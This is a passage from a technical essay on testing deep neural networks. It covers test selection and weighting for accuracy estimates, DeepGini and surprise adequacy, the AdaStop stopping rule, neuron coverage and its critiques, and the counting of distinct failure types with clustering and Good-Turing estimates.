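1. Each unsure image had a 50 in 100 chance of selection, so each failure among them stands for two. The 15 failures found count as 30.
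2. Each confident image had a 50 in 900 chance, so each failure among them stands for 18. The one failure found counts as 18.
3. The total is 48 failures in 1,000 images, or 4.8%.

The estimate is right only on average. It drops to 3.0% if the tester finds no failures among the confident images, and rises to 6.6% if the tester finds two. The mixed sample still has a slightly smaller typical error than a plain random sample of 100, about 1.8 percentage points compared with 2.0, and it finds three times as many failures.

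Weighting can't correct the bias in the sample of 100 images the network was unsure about, because the images it was confident about could never be selected. The tester would see the same 30 failures even if the network had got 200 of those other images wrong.

A tester can also make some inputs more likely to be selected than others. Hu, Guo and colleagues' 2024 survey of 90 papers, *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, describes active testing, a method by Kossen and colleagues. A second model estimates how likely the tested network is to be wrong on each input, and inputs with higher estimates are more likely to be labelled. The second model keeps learning from the new labels.

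### Labelling the most doubtful inputs first

A classifier usually gives each class a probability and answers with the most probable one. DeepGini, which Yang Feng and colleagues published in 2020, uses these probabilities to rank unlabelled inputs. Its score is

1 − Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to class i.

The score is the chance that two classes drawn independently according to these probabilities would differ. It is 0 if the network gives one class a probability of 1, and it is highest if all classes are equally probable. For two inputs and three classes:

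- With probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 0) = 0.5.
- With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the score is 1 − (0.9604 + 0.0001 + 0.0001), or about 0.04.

The tester labels the first input early and the second one late or never. This makes sense if the network is usually right when it is confident. But if the second input is a snow-covered stop sign that the network confidently classifies as a billboard, the tester will find the failure late or never. Labelling the first input may also waste effort, because an ambiguous image gets a high score even if it isn't a valid input.

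Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which existing selection methods could not distinguish failures from correct but uncertain answers, and could not detect confident errors. They list both problems among the pitfalls of this research.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, try to reduce these problems by using the copies of a network that developers often save during training. The method runs up to 30 of these copies on each input and measures how far their probabilities differ from those of the final network. If an early copy gave the stop sign probabilities of 0.40, 0.59 and 0.01, and the final network gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the difference is half of 0.58 + 0.58 + 0, or 0.58. The method averages this difference over the copies, puts the average on the same scale as a measure of the final network's uncertainty, and adds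 the two.

Liu and colleagues report that the method scored 1.5% to 16.6% higher than competing methods on a measure of how early failures are found. The method can raise the rank of a confident error if the network's prediction for that input changed during training, but an input that every copy of the network confidently gets wrong will still rank last.

### Surprise and the Hyundai study

DeepGini needs class probabilities, so it doesn't work for a network that outputs a steering angle. Surprise adequacy instead compares the values the neurons compute for a new input with those they computed for the training data. The further apart the values are, the more surprising the input is and the less reason there is to trust the output.

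In their study of Hyundai's road-image network, Kim and colleagues introduced a fast version of this measure:

surprise = √((a − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − μ)), where

- a is the list of neuron values for the new input,
- μ is the average list for training inputs of the same class,
- S is a table (the covariance matrix) of how much these values vary and how they vary together.

With a single neuron, surprise is the new value's distance from the training average, measured in standard deviations. If the neuron's training values average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a new value of 3.5 has a surprise of 3. An older version, which compares each new input with every stored training example, processed 249 pixels per second. The newer version processed almost 55,000 and ranked the images nearly identically.

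Kim and colleagues calculated the surprise for each class in 2,186 test images and compared it with the network's performance. They measured performance by overlap, which is the area inside both the network's outline and the human outline, divided by the area inside either. More surprising images tended to have less overlap, with rank correlations of −0.72 for the road, −0.61 for road markings, −0.56 for vehicles and −0.46 for lanes (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). The most surprising images showed complex shadows, several vehicles or strong headlights at night.

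The researchers then simulated leaving the least surprising images unlabelled and treating the network's output for them as correct. When they skipped half the images, the overlap was below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of them, for vehicles, lanes and road markings alike. When they skipped 40%, the average overlap for vehicles in the skipped images was almost 0.9.

This may be accurate enough for a rough comparison of two versions of a network, and it halves the labelling work. But an overlap of 0.5 is a lenient standard for safety, since a network can reach it while missing half of a car. Kim and colleagues could measure the errors in the skipped images only because those images already had labels. A team with new images would have to assume that the same relationship holds, or test it by labelling 100 random images from the skipped half. If 5% of the skipped images had serious errors, the team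 would find about five.

### Fifteen selection methods compared

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compared 15 ways of choosing inputs, using each one to select 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs. They tested 13 networks that classify digits, film reviews or Android apps, or steer a car. Besides ordinary test data, they used four kinds of shifted data, in which half the inputs were changed or replaced: corrupted inputs, inputs deliberately altered to fool the network, inputs from a later year, and inputs from another source. They created a fifth kind of shift by changing how common each class was.

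For classifiers, a version of surprise adequacy called DSA was the best at finding failures. It measures whether an input's neuron values are closer to those of training examples from the predicted class or from other classes. On average, 125 inputs selected by DSA contained 105 failures, compared with 59 for DeepGini and about 16 for random selection. DSA was in the best group in 21 of 22 settings.

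The order reversed when Zhang and colleagues used the same selections to estimate accuracy. The estimates were off by 73 percentage points with DSA, 36 with DeepGini and 2 with random selection. These rankings changed little between kinds of shift.

Even four methods designed for estimating accuracy did no better than random selection. One of them, DeepEST, was off by almost 23 points, but this result may understate how well it works. The study used the accuracy on the selected inputs as the estimate and describes no weighting. DeepEST tends to choose likely failures, so without a correction its estimate will be far too low, as in the example with 1,000 images.

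The researchers also retrained the networks on the selected inputs. DSA did worst, with accuracy on the remaining inputs falling by 0.28 percentage points on average. A set made up almost entirely of failures is therefore not necessarily good for training either.

DSA's success at finding failures conflicts with earlier work. Hu and colleagues cite two comparisons in which simple uncertainty measures found failures better than surprise adequacy did. One possible reason is that at least one of those studies scored the ranking of the whole collection, whereas Zhang and colleagues looked only at the first 50 to 200 inputs. A method can be very good at the top of the list and mediocre further down. A team with a larger budget therefore can't assume that DSA is the better choice, although it also did better in one experiment with 500 to 1,000 labels.

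The newer study avoids some of the pitfalls that the survey lists but not all:

- Most earlier studies of failure detection used only ordinary test data. Zhang and colleagues added five kinds of shift.
- About half of the retraining studies tested the network on inputs that included its new training data. Zhang and colleagues kept the two apart.
- Hu and colleagues advise against comparing methods by the number of failures found, because methods can tie at the maximum when there are more failures than labels. Zhang and colleagues do use this number, and in two settings every input that DSA selected was a failure, so a better method could not have scored higher.
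- Studies of accuracy estimates rarely compare methods that need some labels with methods that need none. Zhang and colleagues don't do so either.

Garg and colleagues estimate a network's accuracy on new images without labelling them, by using an existing labelled set to choose a confidence threshold. If the network is right on 95% of the labelled images, the tester finds the confidence that 95% of them exceed, say 0.7. If only 88% of the new images exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 88%. The estimate will be too high if fog makes the network give wrong answers with high confidence.

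### When another label is no longer worth its cost

These methods don't determine how many inputs to label. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stopping rule. If a label costs c, finding a failure is worth v, and the next input has probability p of being a failure, the expected gain from labelling it is v·p − c, so the tester should continue as long as p is greater than c/v. If a label costs $1 and finding a failure is worth $20, the break-even probability is 5%.

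The rule assumes that p falls as testing proceeds, which is plausible when people label the most doubtful inputs first. Because p is unknown, AdaStop estimates it as the share of failures among the last 20 labelled inputs and stops when this share drops below c/v.

Shen and colleagues tried the rule on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network failed on 1,196 of the 10,000 test images. Using DeepGini's order, AdaStop stopped after labelling 2,348 images (23.5%) and had found 945 of the failures (79%). If each failure found is worth 20 dollars and each label costs 1 dollar, the net value was 945 × 20 − 2,348 = 16,552 dollars. Labelling all the images would have yielded 13,920 dollars.

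Stopping early clearly saved money, but AdaStop stopped too early by its own standard because it measures the failure rate over a window of 20 labels. The share of failures in that window can only be a multiple of 0.05, so it is below 0.05 only when it is 0. With any threshold from 0.01 to 0.05, AdaStop therefore stops after 20 labels without a failure. In the experiment, all thresholds in this range did stop at the same point. Shen and colleagues attribute this to sharp drops in the failure rate, but the window size is enough to explain it.

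Twenty labels in a row without a failure are weak evidence of a low failure rate. If results were independent and the true failure rate stayed at p, the chance of no failures in any particular window of 20 labels would be (1 − p)²⁰. AdaStop checks for such a run after every label, so it has many chances to stop by accident. Under the same assumptions, it would take an average of (1 − (1 − p)²⁰) / (p(1 − p)²⁰) labels to complete the first such run.

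| True failure rate | Chance of no failure in a given window of 20 | Average number of labels before such a run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 36 |
| 10% | 12% | 72 |
| 20% | 1.2% | about 430 |
| 30% | 0.08% | about 4,200 |

With thousands of images to label, the rule is therefore likely to stop testing when the failure rate has fallen to around 20%, four times the break-even point. The experiment is consistent with this calculation. A variant that had to label a few more images before stopping soon found a new failure and continued for another 413 labels, which revealed 76 more failures, a rate of 18%.

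The same thing happens when people label images in random order. The failure rate then stays at about 12%, so each label is worth more than it costs and testing should never stop. But AdaStop stopped after about 110 labels on average.

Shen and colleagues also tested more cautious rules on the same images.

| Stopping rule | Labels used | Failures found | Net value in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaStop, window of 20 | 23.5% | 79.0% | 16,552 |
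| 50 labels in a row without a failure | 32.9% | 90.1% | 18,272 |
| 100 labels in a row without a failure | 56.1% | 98.8% | 18,015 |
| Upper confidence limit of the rate below 5% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 17,647 |
| No early stop | 100% | 100% | 13,920 |

All three cautious rules had a higher net value than AdaStop's default. The difference grows if each failure found is worth more. At 100 dollars per failure, labelling breaks even at a failure rate of 1%, but AdaStop with a window of 20 would still stop after 2,348 labels. Its net value would be 92,152 dollars, compared with 109,600 dollars for labelling everything.

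The value of a failure is also hard to set. Labelling a street image finely takes 1.5 hours and costs 9 dollars at 6 dollars per hour, so a threshold of 5% implies that finding a failure is worth 180 dollars. That may be reasonable for a misplaced kerb but not for a pedestrian the network fails to detect. The formula also assigns the same value to the hundredth failure of a given type as to the first.

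### The failures that remain

AdaStop left 7,652 images unlabelled and missed 251 failures among them, about 3.3% of those images. With other networks and collections, it missed between 16% and 35% of the failures. Shen and colleagues don't examine what the missed failures show, but DeepGini's order indicates that the network was more confident about these images than about the ones people labelled.

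That can make them more dangerous in use, because many systems ask a person for help when the network is unsure, and a confident error gets past this safeguard. Entire types of failure may also be missed. If snow makes a network confidently mistake stop signs for billboards, all such images will be near the end of the list, and any stopping rule that relies on the first part will miss them. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the failure rate may not decline steadily when failures cluster in unexpected places.

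Some of the 251 may be label errors rather than failures, and someone has to look at the images to find out.

A tester can do this without labelling all 7,652 by reserving part of the budget for a random sample of the images that the ranking would skip. If 3.3% of those images were failures, a sample of 300 would contain about ten. These would show what kinds of confident error the network makes, and weighting them according to their chance of selection would give an estimate of the total number of failures. If the sample contained no failures, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate among the unlabelled images, or about 77 failures.

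## Counting distinct failures instead of failing inputs

Ten failing inputs could have ten causes or only one. Suppose a digit classifier reads a handwritten four as a nine. A program can make at least 784 new images by copying the 784-pixel original and making a different pixel one shade lighter or darker in each copy. The classifier will probably misread nearly all of them. If the program changes a few pixels at a time, it can soon produce a thousand failing inputs, but they may all be the same type of failure.

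Such copies make a simple count of failing inputs misleading, because it favours a test generator that keeps finding the same type of failure. A network may need only one repair to fix a thousand failures of one type, but 20 repairs to fix 20 failures of different types. Yet the number of failing inputs is the most common measure of how well test generators detect errors, according to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers.

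### Counting active neurons

Recording which lines of code each test runs doesn't show whether several failing inputs repeat the same failure in a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same lines. When Pei and colleagues ran ten random inputs through each of their 15 networks, the inputs ran all of the code in every network.

They instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold t. The table shows the values of five neurons for three images.

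| Neuron | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

With t = 0.5, image A activates only neuron 1, so coverage is 1/5, or 20%. Image B adds neuron 2 and image C adds neuron 3, which brings coverage to 60%. A thousand near-copies of image A, without B and C, would most likely leave coverage at 20%. The measure is attractive because it rises only when an input activates a neuron that no earlier input did.

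The result depends heavily on the threshold t. The same three images cover 80% of the neurons at t = 0.25 and 20% at t = 0.75. The definition does not determine which threshold is right.

Pei and colleagues used an activation threshold of 0.75 when they compared neuron coverage with code coverage. The ten inputs that exercised all the code activated at most 33.1% of the neurons in any network, and only 0.3% in the largest one.

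They also checked whether different inputs activate different neurons. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 46. Neuron coverage therefore reflects the difference between a four and an eight. But a tester can already see that difference, and the experiment doesn't show that two fours misread for different reasons activate different neurons.

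### Distance from the seed

DeepXplore's search rewards images for activating new neurons as well as for making networks disagree. Pei and colleagues tested whether the neuron reward leads to more varied images by running the search three times on 2,000 MNIST seeds, with and without that reward.

| Run | Neuron coverage | Average distance from seed | Disagreements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, without reward | 69.4% | 237.9 | 871 |
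| 1, with reward | 70.6% | 283.3 | 776 |
| 2, without reward | 66.7% | 194.6 | 789 |
| 2, with reward | 67.8% | 253.2 | 680 |
| 3, without reward | 68.9% | 170.8 | 734 |
| 3, with reward | 70.2% | 182.7 | 658 |

With the reward for neuron coverage, the search found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements, but the images were 7% to 30% further from their seeds. Pei and colleagues measure diversity by this distance and conclude that neuron coverage makes the tests more diverse.

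The distance adds up the pixel changes between each generated image and its seed, so it doesn't compare the generated images with each other. Two identical images would both count as diverse if they were far from the seed. The experiment also allowed only lighting changes, so a larger distance mostly means a brighter or darker picture. If darkness causes the error, an even darker picture is another example of the same failure type. A small patch of snow on a stop sign changes few pixels but may reveal a new failure type.

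### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested neuron coverage on a much larger scale in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard attacks, which search for small changes to an image that fool a network, and added a term to each that makes it activate more neurons. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test sets containing more than 200,000 images. The eight networks they tested classified digits or small photographs, or steered a car.

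They then examined whether test sets with higher coverage had three desirable properties, with 64 results for each.

| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More successful attacks | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| More natural images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Predictions spread more evenly over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The last row is the most direct evidence on variety. Higher coverage rarely went with answers spread over more classes, and more often went with answers spread over fewer. The study is limited as evidence about failure types because it counted successful attacks, not their causes, and all its test images came from attacks. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation and don't claim that neuron coverage is useless, but they warn against making it the goal of test generation.

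*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the failures earlier studies credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial inputs. A program that alters images to fool a network will find failures whether or not it also measures coverage.

Coverage can also reach its maximum long before testing is complete. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved close to 100% neuron coverage, and reports that failures still turned up after that. In one of the DeepXplore networks, 10,000 digits reached only 57.7%, though different thresholds may explain much of the gap. DeepXplore needed only nine seeds and less than eight seconds to reach 100% on each digit network, once Pei and colleagues left out layers whose neurons are very hard to activate.

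Invalid images, which nobody could label, can also activate neurons and so make a test set look more thorough. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, measured this on a digit classifier with 52 neurons. The first 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons (69.2%), and adding the first 100 invalid images raised the total to 42 (80.8%). The size of the effect varies, since the invalid images from another generator, DLFuzz, activated no additional neurons.

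In one study of three test generators, a variational autoencoder classified 42% of the tests as invalid on average. A variational autoencoder is a generative model, used here to estimate how typical an image is of the training data. The 42% is only approximate, because results from similar programs differed from people's judgments about a fifth of the time in Riccio and Tonella's study.

### Two attempts to repair coverage

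Dola and colleagues responded by adding the autoencoder's estimate to the generator's search, so that it looks for images that meet the usual goals, such as activating new neurons, and are also typical of the training data. They report that this eliminates invalid tests and produces more valid ones. The method doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its seed's label, and more typical images may be less varied, as Merabishvili and colleagues found with digits.

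The other repair changes the measure. Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, has no threshold. It measures how widely neuron values spread over the test set and how they vary together. For a layer with m neurons, it sums the absolute values of all entries in the covariance matrix, the table of these variations, and divides by m². The final score is the total over all layers.

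Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show with a single neuron why this can go wrong:

1. Two tests give the neuron values of +10 and −10. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 100.
2. The tester adds two tests with values of +5 and −5. The variance falls to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5.
3. The test set now contains everything it did before and more, but its coverage has dropped by more than a third.

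Yuan and colleagues avoid the drop by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the +5 and −5 tests come first, the score is 25, and the other two raise it to 62.5. In the reverse order, the score starts at 100 and stays there. In experiments, the order changed the coverage of the same test set by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell from the score when to stop.

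The two groups also disagree about altered copies. To check whether NLC reflects diversity, Yuan and colleagues assumed that 10,000 real images should score highest, followed by 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images, and then 10,000 such copies. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues object that the network may respond differently to copies that people see as duplicates, so the assumed order isn't a reliable standard. Their objection is reasonable for a measure of neuron activity, but it is also a reason not to use neuron activity to count causes of failure. If none of the 100 original images shows a horse in fog, adding random noise is unlikely to produce one.

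By May 2025, researchers had published 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing. Guo, Tao and colleagues conclude from them that coverage is only weakly linked to qualities such as robustness and fairness, and that increasing it doesn't necessarily reveal more errors.

In one study, neuron coverage rose with the number of classes in the test set but did not indicate errors. Surprise coverage, which measures the range of surprise values the tests reach, indicated errors better but hardly reflected the number of classes. A tester who wants many failures of many kinds needs to measure both errors and variety, and the early measures rarely do both.

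### Choosing images that differ from one another

A tester can also measure diversity in the images, without looking inside the tested network. Aghababaeyan (2024), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability*, a doctoral thesis, recommends a measure called geometric diversity:

1. Run each image through VGG-16, an existing network trained on ImageNet, and record the values near its last layers. These values, or features, can reflect shapes and colours.
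2. Rescale each feature so that it runs from 0 to 1.
3. Put the features into a table V with one row per image, and calculate G = det(V·Vᵀ).

The determinant, det, is the square of the volume that the rows span, which for two images is the square of the area of a parallelogram. With only two features, images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) give G = 1. If the second image has features (0.9, 0.1) instead, it is nearly a copy of the first and G falls to 0.01. If the two images are identical, G is 0.

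A thousand altered copies of one image of a 4 would therefore have a score close to zero. The calculation doesn't require labels or the network being tested. The set can't usefully contain more images than features, because G would then always be 0.

Aghababaeyan compared the diversity of test sets with several kinds of coverage, using four image collections and five network designs. More diverse sets of natural images tended to reveal more distinct faults, while sets with higher coverage did not.

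But a diverse set can contain only easy images. The thesis therefore also presents DeepGD, a method for selecting images that are both diverse and difficult for the network. Suppose a team can label two of three images. Two are nearly identical dark road scenes, each with a 90% chance of failure, and the third is a snow-covered stop sign with a 60% chance. If the team chose by the chance of failure alone, it would label both dark scenes and find 1.8 failures on average, probably of one type. If it chose one dark scene and the stop sign, it would find 1.5 failures on average, but they would probably be of different types.

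### Sorting failures by cause

Claiming that a method reveals more distinct faults requires a way to count them. A simple way is to count the classes in which failures occur. Some studies also calculate how evenly the failures are spread over these classes. But the number of classes can differ from the number of causes. If darkness makes a classifier misread all ten digits, the failures look as varied as possible, although they have one cause. If it misreads only fives, but for four different reasons, the failures all look the same.

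Aghababaeyan uses clustering to group misclassified images by their features and by the kind of mistake the network made, and counts each group as one fault. A thousand copies of the misread four would then count as one fault. Clustering could also give a first estimate of how many distinct faults there are among the roughly 104 digits that LeNet-5 gets wrong on the MNIST test set.

The method assumes that similar images fail for similar reasons, which is plausible but can be wrong. Two dark street scenes may look alike although only one fails because of the darkness, and snow may cause failures in two images that look nothing alike by hiding a stop sign in one and a bicycle in the other. The number of clusters also depends on how similar two images must be to belong together. Because geometric diversity and the clusters both depend on image features, a geometrically diverse set may fall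 into more clusters partly for that reason. The agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than a comparison with causes that people had established independently.

People can investigate whether a group has a single cause. For a group of dark road scenes, they could proceed as follows:

1. Look at the images and describe what they have in common.
2. Collect new images that fit the description, along with similar ones that don't, and compare the failure rates.
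3. Change only the suspected condition. If the network steers correctly once an image is brighter, darkness was at least part of the cause.
4. Retrain the network on some of the images and check whether it also improves on the others, and by more than it would after retraining on ordinary images.

The first step isn't enough, because people can find something in common in almost any group of pictures. Gao and colleagues used the second and fourth steps to check the topics that people found with AdaVision.

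Researchers can also start with a known cause. Dunn and colleagues built faults into networks, each affecting only two classes and based on one recognisable feature, so that they could verify whether a method had detected it. Researchers could check a clustering method in the same way. If a network has five built-in faults and the method finds twelve groups of failures, it has either split some faults or found others that were already there. Dunn and colleagues point out that faults that arise naturally may be harder to recognise.

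### Groups with high error rates

Other tools search labelled images for groups on which a network fails unusually often. Some groups will look bad by chance. Suppose a network fails on 10% of all images, and a tool examines 1,000 groups of 20 images that have nothing to do with the causes of failure. Each group will have two failures on average. The chance of five or more is about 4.3%, so around 43 groups will have a failure rate of at least 25%. On new images of the same kind, their failure rate would return to about 10%.

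This may be one reason the groups Domino found automatically exposed far fewer errors on new pictures than the topics people found with AdaVision. But Gao and colleagues tested Domino's captions as well as its groups, so a real weakness with a poor caption would also have counted against Domino.

### Estimating how much is still missing

Once people have sorted the failures, they can estimate how likely the next failure is to be of a new type. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, requires only two numbers:

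chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ N₁/n, where

- n is the number of failures found so far,
- N₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose people have sorted 200 failures by type, and 18 types have appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 18/200, or 9%. The estimate works because 18 of the 200 failures have a type that doesn't appear among the other 199. If the next failure comes from the same source, its type should be new about as often.

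We can check the estimate on the earlier example of twenty equally common failure types, each with a frequency of one in 10,000. After 10,000 random tests, the tester has seen about 20 failures, and about 7.4 types have appeared exactly once. The estimate is 7.4/20, or 37%. About 7.4 of the twenty types are still unseen, so the true chance is also 37%.

With a single sample, the estimate is less exact. If another ten types had appeared exactly twice among the 200 failures, a standard approximation would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 15%. The estimate also doesn't show how many types are missing. The remaining 9% could consist of 90 types that each account for one failure in a thousand, or 900 types that are ten times rarer. One of the missing types may also be far more dangerous than any already found.

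If a network fails on 2% of inputs and each failure has a 9% chance of being a new type, about one random input in 560 will reveal one. A team can then compare the cost of labelling 560 images with the value of learning about another type, which they couldn't do from the count of failing inputs alone.

The calculation assumes that the failures are independent draws from one unchanging source. Altered copies violate this assumption badly. If the tester adds a thousand copies of a misread four whose type has already appeared several times, N₁ stays at 18 but n rises to 1,200. The estimate falls from 9% to 1.5%, although the copies add no information about unseen types of failure. Consecutive video frames have a similar effect. If a selection method puts the inputs the network is least sure about first, the estimate applies only to failures among those inputs, not to confident errors.

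The estimate also depends on how people define the types. One person may treat snow on stop signs and snow on bicycles as a single type, while another separates them and also distinguishes light snow from heavy snow. The second person will probably have more types that appear only once. If the number of these types rises from 18 to 40, the estimate for the same 200 images rises from 9% to 20%. People should therefore agree on the definitions before sorting, and have someone else sort part of the sample to see how much the result changes.

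These limits matter most for tests that people invent. Suppose a tester writes three templates for negated sentences and collects 200 failures, with dozens from each template. If each template counts as a type, no type appears only once and the estimate is 0%. That is correct for further sentences from the same three templates, but it doesn't cover failures involving verb tense or the order of events, so a low estimate may only mean that the tester didn't think of other templates.

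None of these studies counts the failure types that occur in actual use and measures what share a hand-made test set missed. The best evidence comes from particular cases, such as the snow-covered stop signs found with AdaVision and the bugs that Microsoft's team had missed before using CheckList. These cases show that careful teams overlook whole types of failure, but not how many. A team could roughly estimate the share by sorting the failures from a random sample of real inputs into types and checking how many of those types its hand-made tests had already revealed.
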